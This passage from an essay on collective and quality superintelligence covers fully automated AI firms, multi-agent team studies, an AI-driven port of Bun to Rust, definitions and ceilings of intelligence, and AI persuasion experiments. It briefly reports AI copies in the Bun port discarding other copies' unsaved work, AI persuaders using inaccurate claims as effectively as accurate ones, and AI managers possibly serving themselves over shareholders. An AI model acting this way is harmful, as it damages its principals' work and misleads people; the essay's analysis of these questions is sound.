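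The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel applied the same idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It describes a future firm whose workers are all AIs that can do almost anything a person can. Google could then have a million copies of its best engineer, each with the judgement the engineer had built up over a career. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together, and replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive. Because the firm would spread the cost of training over all the copies, it could afford to give each one expertise that would take a person decades to acquire.

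Copying minds would almost eliminate the time spent training newcomers, which is one cause of Brooks's law. A copy made in the middle of a project can start with everything the original knew about it, so nobody has to stop work to teach it. But copying wouldn't speed up a task that can't be divided.

Its effect on communication is less clear. Patel expects copies to exchange their internal numerical representations directly, with almost no misunderstanding, and a central AI to absorb what all the others learn. Even if transmission were perfect, copies would still need time to take in the messages. If a million copies each send one page to all the others, every copy has nearly a million pages to read. Patel suggests in a footnote that firms may prefer their AIs to communicate in separate tokens, since having to compress information can turn it into insight.

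Shared goals would reduce what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests at their employer's expense. Patel argues that this problem would disappear inside the firm but get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders, who would know far less about the business than the managers. He also thinks such firms could evolve in a way that present companies can't, because an AI firm could copy its entire staff, while a successful company today can't reliably reproduce its culture in a new one. Patel was only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. A thousand copies of a successful team would also share its mistakes, and the essay gives this much less attention than the benefits.

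### Teams of language models

Researchers can already test some of this with present-day agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Each team had the same total amount of computing as a single agent, so each member had less.

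The results varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the single agent's average success rate on five of the six benchmarks, and the relative change for the best and worst team structures.

| Task | Single agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
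| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial tasks divided naturally. One agent could examine news and regulation, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combined their findings. In the planning tasks, agents had to craft objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which all of them could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

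These two tasks differ in how well a single agent does on them, as well as in divisibility. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Single agents were above this level on the planning task and below it on the financial one. With only six benchmarks, the two explanations are hard to separate. The office tasks provide some evidence, because single agents did even better on them than on planning, yet no team structure lost more than 11%. A high starting score therefore doesn't seem enough to explain losses of 39% to 70%.

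The fixed budget limits what these results imply about collective superintelligence. The number of turns a team used grew roughly as its size to the power of 1.72, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. Because the agents shared a fixed amount of computation, those in teams of more than three or four had little left for their own reasoning. An operator with more hardware could give every agent a full budget, but the study doesn't show how such a team would perform. It also tested no teams larger than nine.

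*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for Brooks's pattern in teams of agents that build applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept increasing. These figures measure what a team costs to run, so a company that badly wanted its application sooner might still choose a larger team.

### Porting Bun

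A much larger team can work if the task suits it. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and until 2026 its developers wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral source.

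The Zig code came to 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner set up about 50 workflows, loops in which some copies wrote code, others looked for faults and others applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once. After 11 days, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer, the Rust version passed the whole test suite on every platform. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

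Several features made this job unusually easy to divide. The old program already determined what the new one should do, so the copies had few design decisions to agree on. The old program also consisted of separate files, and Sumner asked for a close translation of each one. He first settled the common questions in a three-hour conversation with Claude, which produced a written guide for every copy, and he tried the method on three files before starting on the rest. Bun's tests also provided a good way to verify the work. They contain more than a million individual checks, and because they are written in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.

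Even so, the copies interfered with one another's work. About two minutes into the full run, several of them used commands that hid or discarded unsaved changes in the folder they all shared. Sumner banned those commands and split the copies into four groups with separate folders. Later, one slow search could stop the whole machine from reading its disk for minutes at a time.

The record of saved changes also shows that the copies added almost 800,000 lines on the first day, counting lines they later rewrote, but none of the code worked yet. They spent most of the remaining ten days getting it to compile, start and pass its tests, which had to happen in that order. The work within each stage could still be divided. For example, the compiler at one point listed about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the 64 copies.

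Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days would work about 16,900 hours, while three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours in a year. The true total was lower because 64 was the peak number of copies. Still, on these numbers, the port could have finished so early just because many copies worked nonstop, even if each got less done per hour than an engineer.

Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a copy had translated a check that also performed a necessary step. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so that version skipped the step. Two reviewing copies had read every line of the translation and missed these faults. This is what one would expect if copies of a model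 share blind spots, though human reviewers might have missed them too.

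## What it means to reach better answers, and whether there is a ceiling

Bostrom's two analogies for quality superintelligence, to animals and to people who lack a particular mental capability, support different conclusions. The gap between humans and animals is good evidence that minds can differ enormously for reasons other than speed. As Hutter points out, people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, although nobody can say exactly which human capacity makes the difference. Brain size doesn't explain the difference either, since an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's. But the comparison partly reflects collective intelligence. Mathematics took many people many generations to work out, and a person who grew up alone would probably invent very little of it. Language and long-term planning are better evidence for quality, because small, isolated groups of people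 have them too.

The other analogy is with people who can't recognise faces, although their eyesight and general intelligence are normal. Looking at a face for longer doesn't help them much, so they learn to identify friends by voice, hair or walk. This suggests that a single faculty can make a large difference to what a mind does easily, and that all humans might lack some faculty that another kind of mind could have. However, people who lack a faculty can often do the same task more slowly in another way, so the analogy is weaker evidence that lacking a faculty makes a task impossible.

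In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) gives examples of abilities that all humans lack. People are excellent at finding their way in two dimensions, worse in three, and nearly helpless in four. If they see a few points on a flat map, they can quickly draw a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Chollet attributes this to the human brain having evolved for navigation, which has little in common with finding the longest route. But ordinary software already multiplies ten-digit numbers and works in four dimensions, so gaining one of these abilities would not necessarily make a mind much more powerful.

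Neither analogy defines intelligence. James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, considered this the biggest problem with Bostrom's book. In his reading, Bostrom uses "intelligence" sometimes for the ability to do most things a human mind can do, sometimes for a single measurable quantity like IQ, and sometimes for just skill at prediction and planning. Fodor argued that Bostrom's case works only because he switches between these meanings. A machine that can do everything humans can do will be good at building AI, but its separate skills may not grow together. A single quantity could feed back on itself and grow exponentially, but a high score on it wouldn't guarantee talent for building AI.

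One reader replied that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning ability, and that an AI could improve several of them at once. If so, rapid self-improvement would not require intelligence to be a single quantity. This seems right, but it leaves open which abilities would have to improve and how anyone would recognise a mind that was better overall.

### Three ways to test for better answers

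The simplest test of quality is whether one mind scores higher than another in the same time. An exam works this way, but its scores can reflect speed as well as quality. If two copies of the same mind sit a three-hour exam and one thinks ten times faster, the fast copy will probably score higher. To compare quality, the examiner would have to stop the fast copy after 18 minutes, when it would have done as much thinking as the slow copy does in three hours. Even then, a higher score might only reflect better preparation.

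A stricter test is whether one mind solves problems that the other would not solve in any practical amount of time. This is closest to Bostrom's definition. An experimenter could give the weaker mind ten times as long, then a hundred times, and see how its score changes. If it solves 40%, 50% and 60% of the problems, the extra time is partly making up for its lower ability. If it solves 40%, 44% and 45%, the remaining problems probably need something other than more time. The experiment can't prove that the weaker mind would never succeed, because it might still have a new idea after years without progress. The test therefore has to define a practical amount of time, such as the length of a human career or the age of a civilisation. It doesn't address whether a person could in principle compute anything, given unlimited time and paper.

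Chollet proposed a third test, which compares how much minds learn from the same experience. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

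A fair comparison also has to allow for how much the test differs from the practice, which Chollet calls generalisation difficulty. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest computer program that produces s, and H(s | t) the length of the shortest program that produces s when it is given t. Let P be the shortest solution that does perfectly in practice, and Q the shortest solution that does well enough in the test. Then

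generalisation difficulty = H(Q | P) / H(Q)

If Q takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but only 200 bits for someone who already has P, the difficulty is 0.2. The difficulty is zero if the practice solution also passes the test, and close to one if the practice solution gives almost no help.

Chollet did not claim that his was the only correct definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) includes the objection that the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to efficient learning, although efficient learning is one sign of it. A practical objection is that a model might learn inefficiently and still be useful, for example by finding a cure for a disease after reading more than a person could read in ten thousand lifetimes. Efficient learning matters most when experience is scarce. An astronomer who gets one new image a night can't get images sooner by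 thinking faster, but a better learner could get more out of each one. Chollet saw no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper limit.

### A measure that leaves out speed

There have been attempts to turn "better" into a single number. The best known is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In plain words, they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, express this as

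Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here π is an agent, which chooses each action based on everything it has observed so far. μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

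V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total can't exceed one, so that no single environment can contribute an unlimited amount. The sum Σ runs over all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those with some randomness.

K(μ) measures the complexity of the environment μ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. An agent adds about one millionth to its score by earning the full reward in a 20-bit environment, and about ten times as much by earning only 1% of the reward in a 10-bit environment.

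These weights favour generality. Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have earned the most reward would score higher, since it can make some progress in many environments.

Speed of thought doesn't enter the formula. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as the agent needs to choose each action. Two agents that always choose the same actions therefore have the same Υ, even if one takes a second per action and the other a century. On this measure, an emulation that runs a million times faster than the person it copies is no more intelligent than that person. Legg and Hutter left out computing resources on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just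 because its brain was smaller. Like Chollet's definition, though, the measure favors agents that learn from few observations, because an agent that needs more turns to discover what works earns less reward in the meantime.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no computer program can work out K for every environment. Υ also depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable choice of machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. Legg and Hutter accept that the choice can change which of two agents ranks higher, but expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

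*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to the weights. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. Chollet goes further and rejects an absolute scale. He thinks researchers can only assess intelligence over a specific range of tasks, which for now has to be the range that matters to humans. Such a test would show whether an AI is better than people at the things they care about, but it could miss talents that no human has, which are what make quality superintelligence interesting.

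### Why quality has no natural unit

Even if everyone agreed on which minds were better, they could still disagree about how much better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with chess, where players and programs have Elo ratings. If two ratings differ by D, and we ignore draws, the odds in favour of the stronger side are 10^(D/400) to one. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale.

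Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 points a year.

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Its chance of winning rises by 41 percentage points in the first four years and by less than one in the last four, so by that measure its progress seems almost over. All three descriptions are true, and Ord sees little agreement about which scale is the natural one, or whether there is one.

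For this reason, claims that an AI is "twice as intelligent" or that progress is "slowing down" don't mean much until someone names the scale. The ranking doesn't depend on the scale, because the program is stronger after eight years than after four in every column. To give "vastly" in Bostrom's definition a definite meaning, we would have to express the difference in some other unit, such as the money the better answers earn or the time a weaker mind would need to find them.

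### Where ability runs out

Some tasks have a best possible performance. Hutter's simplest example is a world containing only games of tic-tac-toe. A perfect strategy never loses, and a child can learn one, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a child who plays it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which a program could in theory find by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. There are far too many positions to do this in practice, so programs can keep improving but are unlikely ever to become perfect. Hutter suspected that there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

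Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. If a perfect chess player started without a queen, a strong human would usually win.

The Legg–Hutter scale also has a maximum. Υ lies between zero and one, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest score. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it, but real agents could get closer and closer to its score.

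The choice of scale also affects what a ceiling looks like. Hutter imagined a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. If we measure 1/(1−I) instead, the same program's intelligence goes to infinity, though it plays no differently. Ord gives a similar example from engineering. A machine that gets 99% of its tasks right completes about 100 tasks per failure, and at 99.99% it completes about 10,000. At 100%, the number is infinite, but the machine has only stopped making mistakes at those tasks.

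So we can't infer from the existence of a maximum how far below it humans are. Hutter found no good argument that humans are near the top. He doubted that they are, but couldn't rule it out, because behaviour that looks irrational often turns out to be sensible once we know what the person wanted. He also pointed out that a small difference near the top could be decisive. A fraction of a second can decide a race, and a tiny advantage might decide which of several highly intelligent agents gets most of the resources.

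An AI might also stop improving well below any theoretical maximum. Ord lists several possible causes. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be much worse than the best possible program. There may be too little training data about skills that people find hard to put into words. The AI that starts the process of improvement may have flaws that stop it from going further.

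Some limits come from the world and not from the mind. AI Impacts discusses one of them in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a small error of measurement soon ruins a forecast. If an error doubles every d days, and the forecast becomes useless once an initial error e has grown to E, the forecast lasts

d × log₂(E/e) days

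If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, and another ten days requires another thousandfold improvement. With the same measurements, even a forecaster with perfect judgement can't get past this limit by thinking for longer.

Some long-range predictions are possible despite this limit. Anyone in London can predict that next July will be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day that month. Someone who can act on a system also may not need long forecasts. A pilot, for example, can correct the plane's course after each gust of wind without having predicted it.

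### Are people already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI can far surpass people at a task like chess, but they think few real-world tasks are like that. In many tasks, they argue, chance matters so much that trained humans are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested.

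*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test so far of the claim about persuasion. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. For comparison, some talked to an AI about a neutral topic instead.

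The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others were the top performers in a persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 members of the public. A third group were professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations.

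| Human persuaders | Number | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems changed opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 took part. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they changed opinions by 9.7 points on average, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

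The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With messages of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from speed and quantity. At full speed it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was restricted. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more, but it does show how easily speed can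 look like quality in a test with a fixed time limit. With the same output per minute, the AI matched some of the world's best debaters in persuasiveness but did not surpass them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with people who had talked about something neutral, those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

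These results are evidence against the idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They are weaker evidence against what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Participants lost nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, and giving away part of £1 is only a minor act against one's own interests. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. People might resist more if their savings were at stake, or trust a friend more than any AI.

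The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with a superhuman persuader may therefore change much less than the immediate results suggest, though nobody yet knows what a long series of conversations would do.

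The claim about forecasting needs a different kind of test, because forecasters can be right for the wrong reasons. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that each of many events has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and gets an average score of 0.21. One who says 60% gets 0.22, and one who knows nothing and always says 50% gets 0.25. Even a perfect forecaster would therefore beat one who knows nothing by only 0.04 on these events.

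However, the ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows. An election may look like a 70% chance to someone who reads the national polls, and a 95% chance to someone who has also read every local newspaper. If both probabilities are accurate given what each person has read, the better-informed forecaster can expect a score of about 0.05. An AI that reads far more than any team of people could therefore lower the best expected score, provided that the extra material contains useful information. Human forecasters also don't seem to reach the limit easily. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research on "superforecasters", people who consistently beat others in prediction tournaments. Ordinary forecasters were therefore not at the limit, and showing that superforecasters are would take separate evidence.

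Small differences between forecasters also take many questions to detect. In the example with 70% events, the perfect forecaster's expected lead over the one who says 60% would reach twice its standard error after about 340 unrelated questions. In a tournament of 50 questions, the worse forecaster would come out ahead about 22% of the time.

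## Can more time or more minds make up for less ability?

If more time could always make up for less ability, an operator with a weaker model could buy faster chips or run more copies and eventually get every answer a better model could give. There are short arguments for and against this view, but each depends on a premise that is true of only some problems.

### A dog with a thousand years to think

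Vinge doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, a dog would do that much thinking in about nine hours. To draw a conclusion about superintelligence from this, we have to assume that the faster dog is otherwise the same, that some insights are beyond it however long it thinks, and that a superintelligence could be as far above humans as humans are above dogs.

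The dog might not stay the same. To think for a thousand years, it would need a memory that doesn't fill up and a mind that doesn't wear out. Vinge expected even a human-equivalent mind, running a million times faster, to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind. He also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. If so, extra time would stop being useful to humans too.

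Some insights are almost certainly beyond a dog. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used this point against predictions of runaway progress in AI. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarise his argument: a dog will never beat a decent chess player, however fast it thinks, so faster computers need not become smarter than people. One of the two replies they mention is that brain emulation would provide a human-level mind to speed up, rather than a dog's. This answers Walsh, but not Vinge, who was already asking how far speed alone could take a human-equivalent mind.

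The other reply is that an AI could also improve by acquiring good mental representations. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) uses this term for the structures in an expert's mind that show what matters in a situation, what will probably happen next and what to do. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once how to respond. A novice has to reason through the options and often does badly because he doesn't know which facts are relevant.

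Sotala also describes a professor who predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would develop after socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts named two of these factors, could not work out how the economy would respond, and mostly fell back on their political views. Another afternoon of thought probably wouldn't have helped them much, but several years of study might have, because people acquire representations like the professor's through practice. More time can therefore increase ability if the mind can learn the representation and gets feedback on its performance, but a dog could not learn to plan in chess even with a thousand years of practice.

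The remaining assumption is that humans could be to a superintelligence what dogs are to humans. The main objection is that humans accumulate methods. A dog that lived a thousand years would end with much the same methods it had in its first year, but people invented writing, algebra, controlled experiments and computers, each of which made further discoveries possible. If this process has no limit, a fast human-level mind might eventually understand anything. Comparing humans with dogs can't show whether there is a limit, because dogs barely accumulate methods.

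### Could a person work it out by hand?

The theory of computation seems to show that there is no limit to what more time can make up for. *Superintelligence 5* paraphrases a note in Bostrom's book that presents the argument as a puzzle. A Turing machine is a very simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. As far as anyone knows, it can carry out every computation that any other computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do whatever a Turing machine does. If thinking is computation, a person could therefore carry out every thought of a quality superintelligence, and the only difference would be that the person was much slower.

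The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, defends a similar view in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that brains are limited only by their speed and memory, and that people can extend both with whatever technology a rival mind uses. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things that humans never could, much as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special hardware for such understanding would have to be a computer, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job when connected to a human brain. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to reach any explanation that any other being can.

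The time required makes this irrelevant in practice. Suppose a language model needs 2×10^11 arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second without a break would need about 6,300 years to produce that token. A person working a million times faster would need 2.3 days, and about four years for a page of 500 words. The model would also have roughly a hundred billion adjustable numbers, which would fill a hundred million pages at a thousand numbers a page. Deutsch accepts that such limits exist, and says that some problems of finding the shortest route between many cities would take a brain longer than the age of the universe.

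People also make mistakes. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one participant who had imitated a Turing machine in a class thought that even a massive team would find it hard. Another replied that people could organise the work to resist errors, which the arithmetic supports. If a person gets 1% of the operations wrong, at random, doing each one 17 times and taking the majority result gives a more than 99% chance of producing the whole token without an error, but it raises the time from 6,300 years to more than 100,000.

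A deeper problem is that following a procedure is different from finding it. Someone who calculated a model's answer by hand would not need to understand the question, or even know that the symbols were words. The ability would come from the model's hundred billion numbers, which someone else would have had to supply. A participant in the same discussion imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast computer. The monkey would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them.

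Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could install a human mind in its brain. If he is right, an ape's brain can run much the same programs as ours, yet no ape has done physics. Minds with similar hardware can therefore differ enormously in what they can work out. To conclude that nothing could surpass people except in speed and memory, Deutsch also has to assume that a mind either has the full ability to create explanations or lacks it entirely, and that humans have it.

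Patel questioned this assumption with examples from people and animals. He cited a survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they learned the necessary language, logic and mathematics, and that they lacked mainly the knowledge and the wish to acquire it. Patel found it odd that people would choose to do badly on tests and take lower-paid jobs. He also described a cat that worked out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, which seemed to him a limited form of creativity. If limited creativity is possible, human creativity could be limited too. Deutsch thought the cat was running a sophisticated inherited program. Neither proposed an experiment that would settle the matter.

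Even if a fast mind could match a better one on a given problem, the speed it needed would depend on the problem. Another participant in the reading group gave the example of switching from a method that takes about n² steps to one that takes about n log₂ n. In sorting a list, for instance, the slower method compares every item with every other, while the faster one sorts small groups and then merges them.

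| Items in the list | Steps, simple method | Steps, better method | Speed-up the simple method needs to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times |

No fixed speed-up makes up for the worse method, because the gap between the two methods grows with the length of the list. Some improvements aren't equivalent to any speed-up. If a method never gets closer than 20% to the best possible answer, running it faster won't get it within 15%, while a better method might get there on its first run.

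Speed is still hard to separate from ability. Hutter asked whether one program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same outputs but produces them more efficiently. The more efficient program would get more done over a long period, and an observer who saw only the results could easily call it cleverer.

### Searching through every answer

A person who doesn't have the right procedure could look for it by trying every possible one. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described an efficient way to do this, now called Levin search. A computer runs all possible programs side by side and gives each a share of the available time that halves with every extra bit of length. A verifier checks whatever they produce. If a program of L bits would find the answer and have it checked in t steps, the whole search takes at most roughly

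2^L × t steps

The search requires no insight, so enough time can replace ability on questions with a verifier. But the time needed grows rapidly with the length of the program. Suppose t is 1,000 and the computer does a billion steps a second. The search could take 18 minutes for a 30-bit program, 36 years for a 50-bit program, and about 40 million billion years for a 100-bit program. Most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits.

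A million is about 2^20, so a computer that runs a million times faster can find programs only 20 bits longer in the same time. That is about 20 more yes-or-no choices, or six more digits of a combination lock. A million copies of the original computer would help about as much, because each could test a different share of the candidates. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, since readers can often guess what comes next. Even an excellent guesser who tried a million times as many texts would therefore get only about 20 letters further, or around four words.

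Greater ability, unlike more time or more minds, reduces the number of options at each step. Imagine a proof of 50 steps. A weak mathematician sees ten plausible moves at each step, and a strong one sees two, always including the right one. The weak mathematician has 10^50 possible sequences to try, and the strong one has about 10^15. At a billion sequences a second, the strong mathematician needs at most about 13 days. The weak one would have to be about 10^35 times faster to finish in the same time.

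Real programs also differ in whether they can use extra time. According to Hutter, some search and planning programs find the best possible answer in simple, well-defined settings if they have unlimited computation. In more realistic settings, where a program has to learn how its environment works, most stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. The exception, AIXI, would need infinite computation.

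Many important questions have no test for whether an answer is right. Exhaustive search could produce every possible constitution of up to 10,000 words, including the one that would serve a country best, but the searchers would still have to recognise it. On such questions, more time or more minds can help only as far as the searchers' judgement allows.

Sotala shows that judgement also depends on feedback. He cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions in which experts tend to perform well, including weather forecasting, accounting and chess, with those in which they don't, including clinical psychology, stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Weather forecasters face the same kind of task every day and soon learn whether they were right, whereas an intelligence analyst's tasks may all be different, and nobody ever finds out whether many of the analyst's judgements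 were right. Without that feedback, a mind with a thousand years to practise intelligence analysis might spend most of that time repeating the same mistakes.

Poor feedback would be a problem for a quality superintelligence too, since it would also have to acquire its judgement. It might develop good judgement in fields with quick feedback and then apply it elsewhere, but only if the fields had enough in common. It might also find patterns that people miss. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed theories and learned from them which signs to look for, and Sotala suggests that other fields that now seem unpredictable could change in the same way.

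### Dividing thought into small pieces

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way for many short periods of thought to replace one long one. A person has a short time to answer a question. She can pass parts of it to copies of herself, who can pass smaller parts to further copies, and she then combines their answers into her own. Christiano wanted to get answers that no individual could reach, from a process that people could still understand and trust.

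If every copy works for 15 minutes and asks ten others, down to six levels below the first, about 1.1 million copies take part. Together they do 139 working years of thinking in under two hours. The proposal works only if long thoughts can be split into pieces that someone can handle without knowing the rest.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), by the non-profit research organisation Ought, describes a simple test of this with people. The researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step, without seeing the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by identifying an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of only a few steps.

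Even occasional disagreement does a lot of damage. If participants correctly accept a valid step 90% of the time, and one rejection is enough to reject the argument, they will accept a valid ten-step argument only 35% of the time. Several people could vote on each step, but they might all make the same mistake because they haven't seen the review. The experiment shows that dividing an argument is difficult for people with little context and brief instructions. More skilled participants might do considerably better.

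Some problems are hard to divide because their parts all interact. According to research that Sotala cites, people can usually follow about three causes through six changes when they simulate events in their heads. Ten causes form 45 pairs, which a group could divide among its members. But if the effect of each pair depends on a third cause, there are 120 combinations of three, and someone still has to combine the findings. Bostrom expected a loosely organised collective to fail on such problems, especially if nobody could check the steps separately or if the solution needed a new way of thinking.

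Forecasting provides some evidence that groups can make up for part of a gap in ability. In a tournament Sotala describes, thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events. Superforecasters had an average Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.125 in the first year, compared with 0.185 for other participants. Teams scored 0.025 to 0.05 better than individuals with comparable training, or about 40 to 80 percent of that gap. The comparison is rough because the organisers picked the superforecasters partly for their scores that year, and some of them had probably been lucky. The teams also discussed whole questions, which is easier than combining answers from people who have each seen only a fragment.

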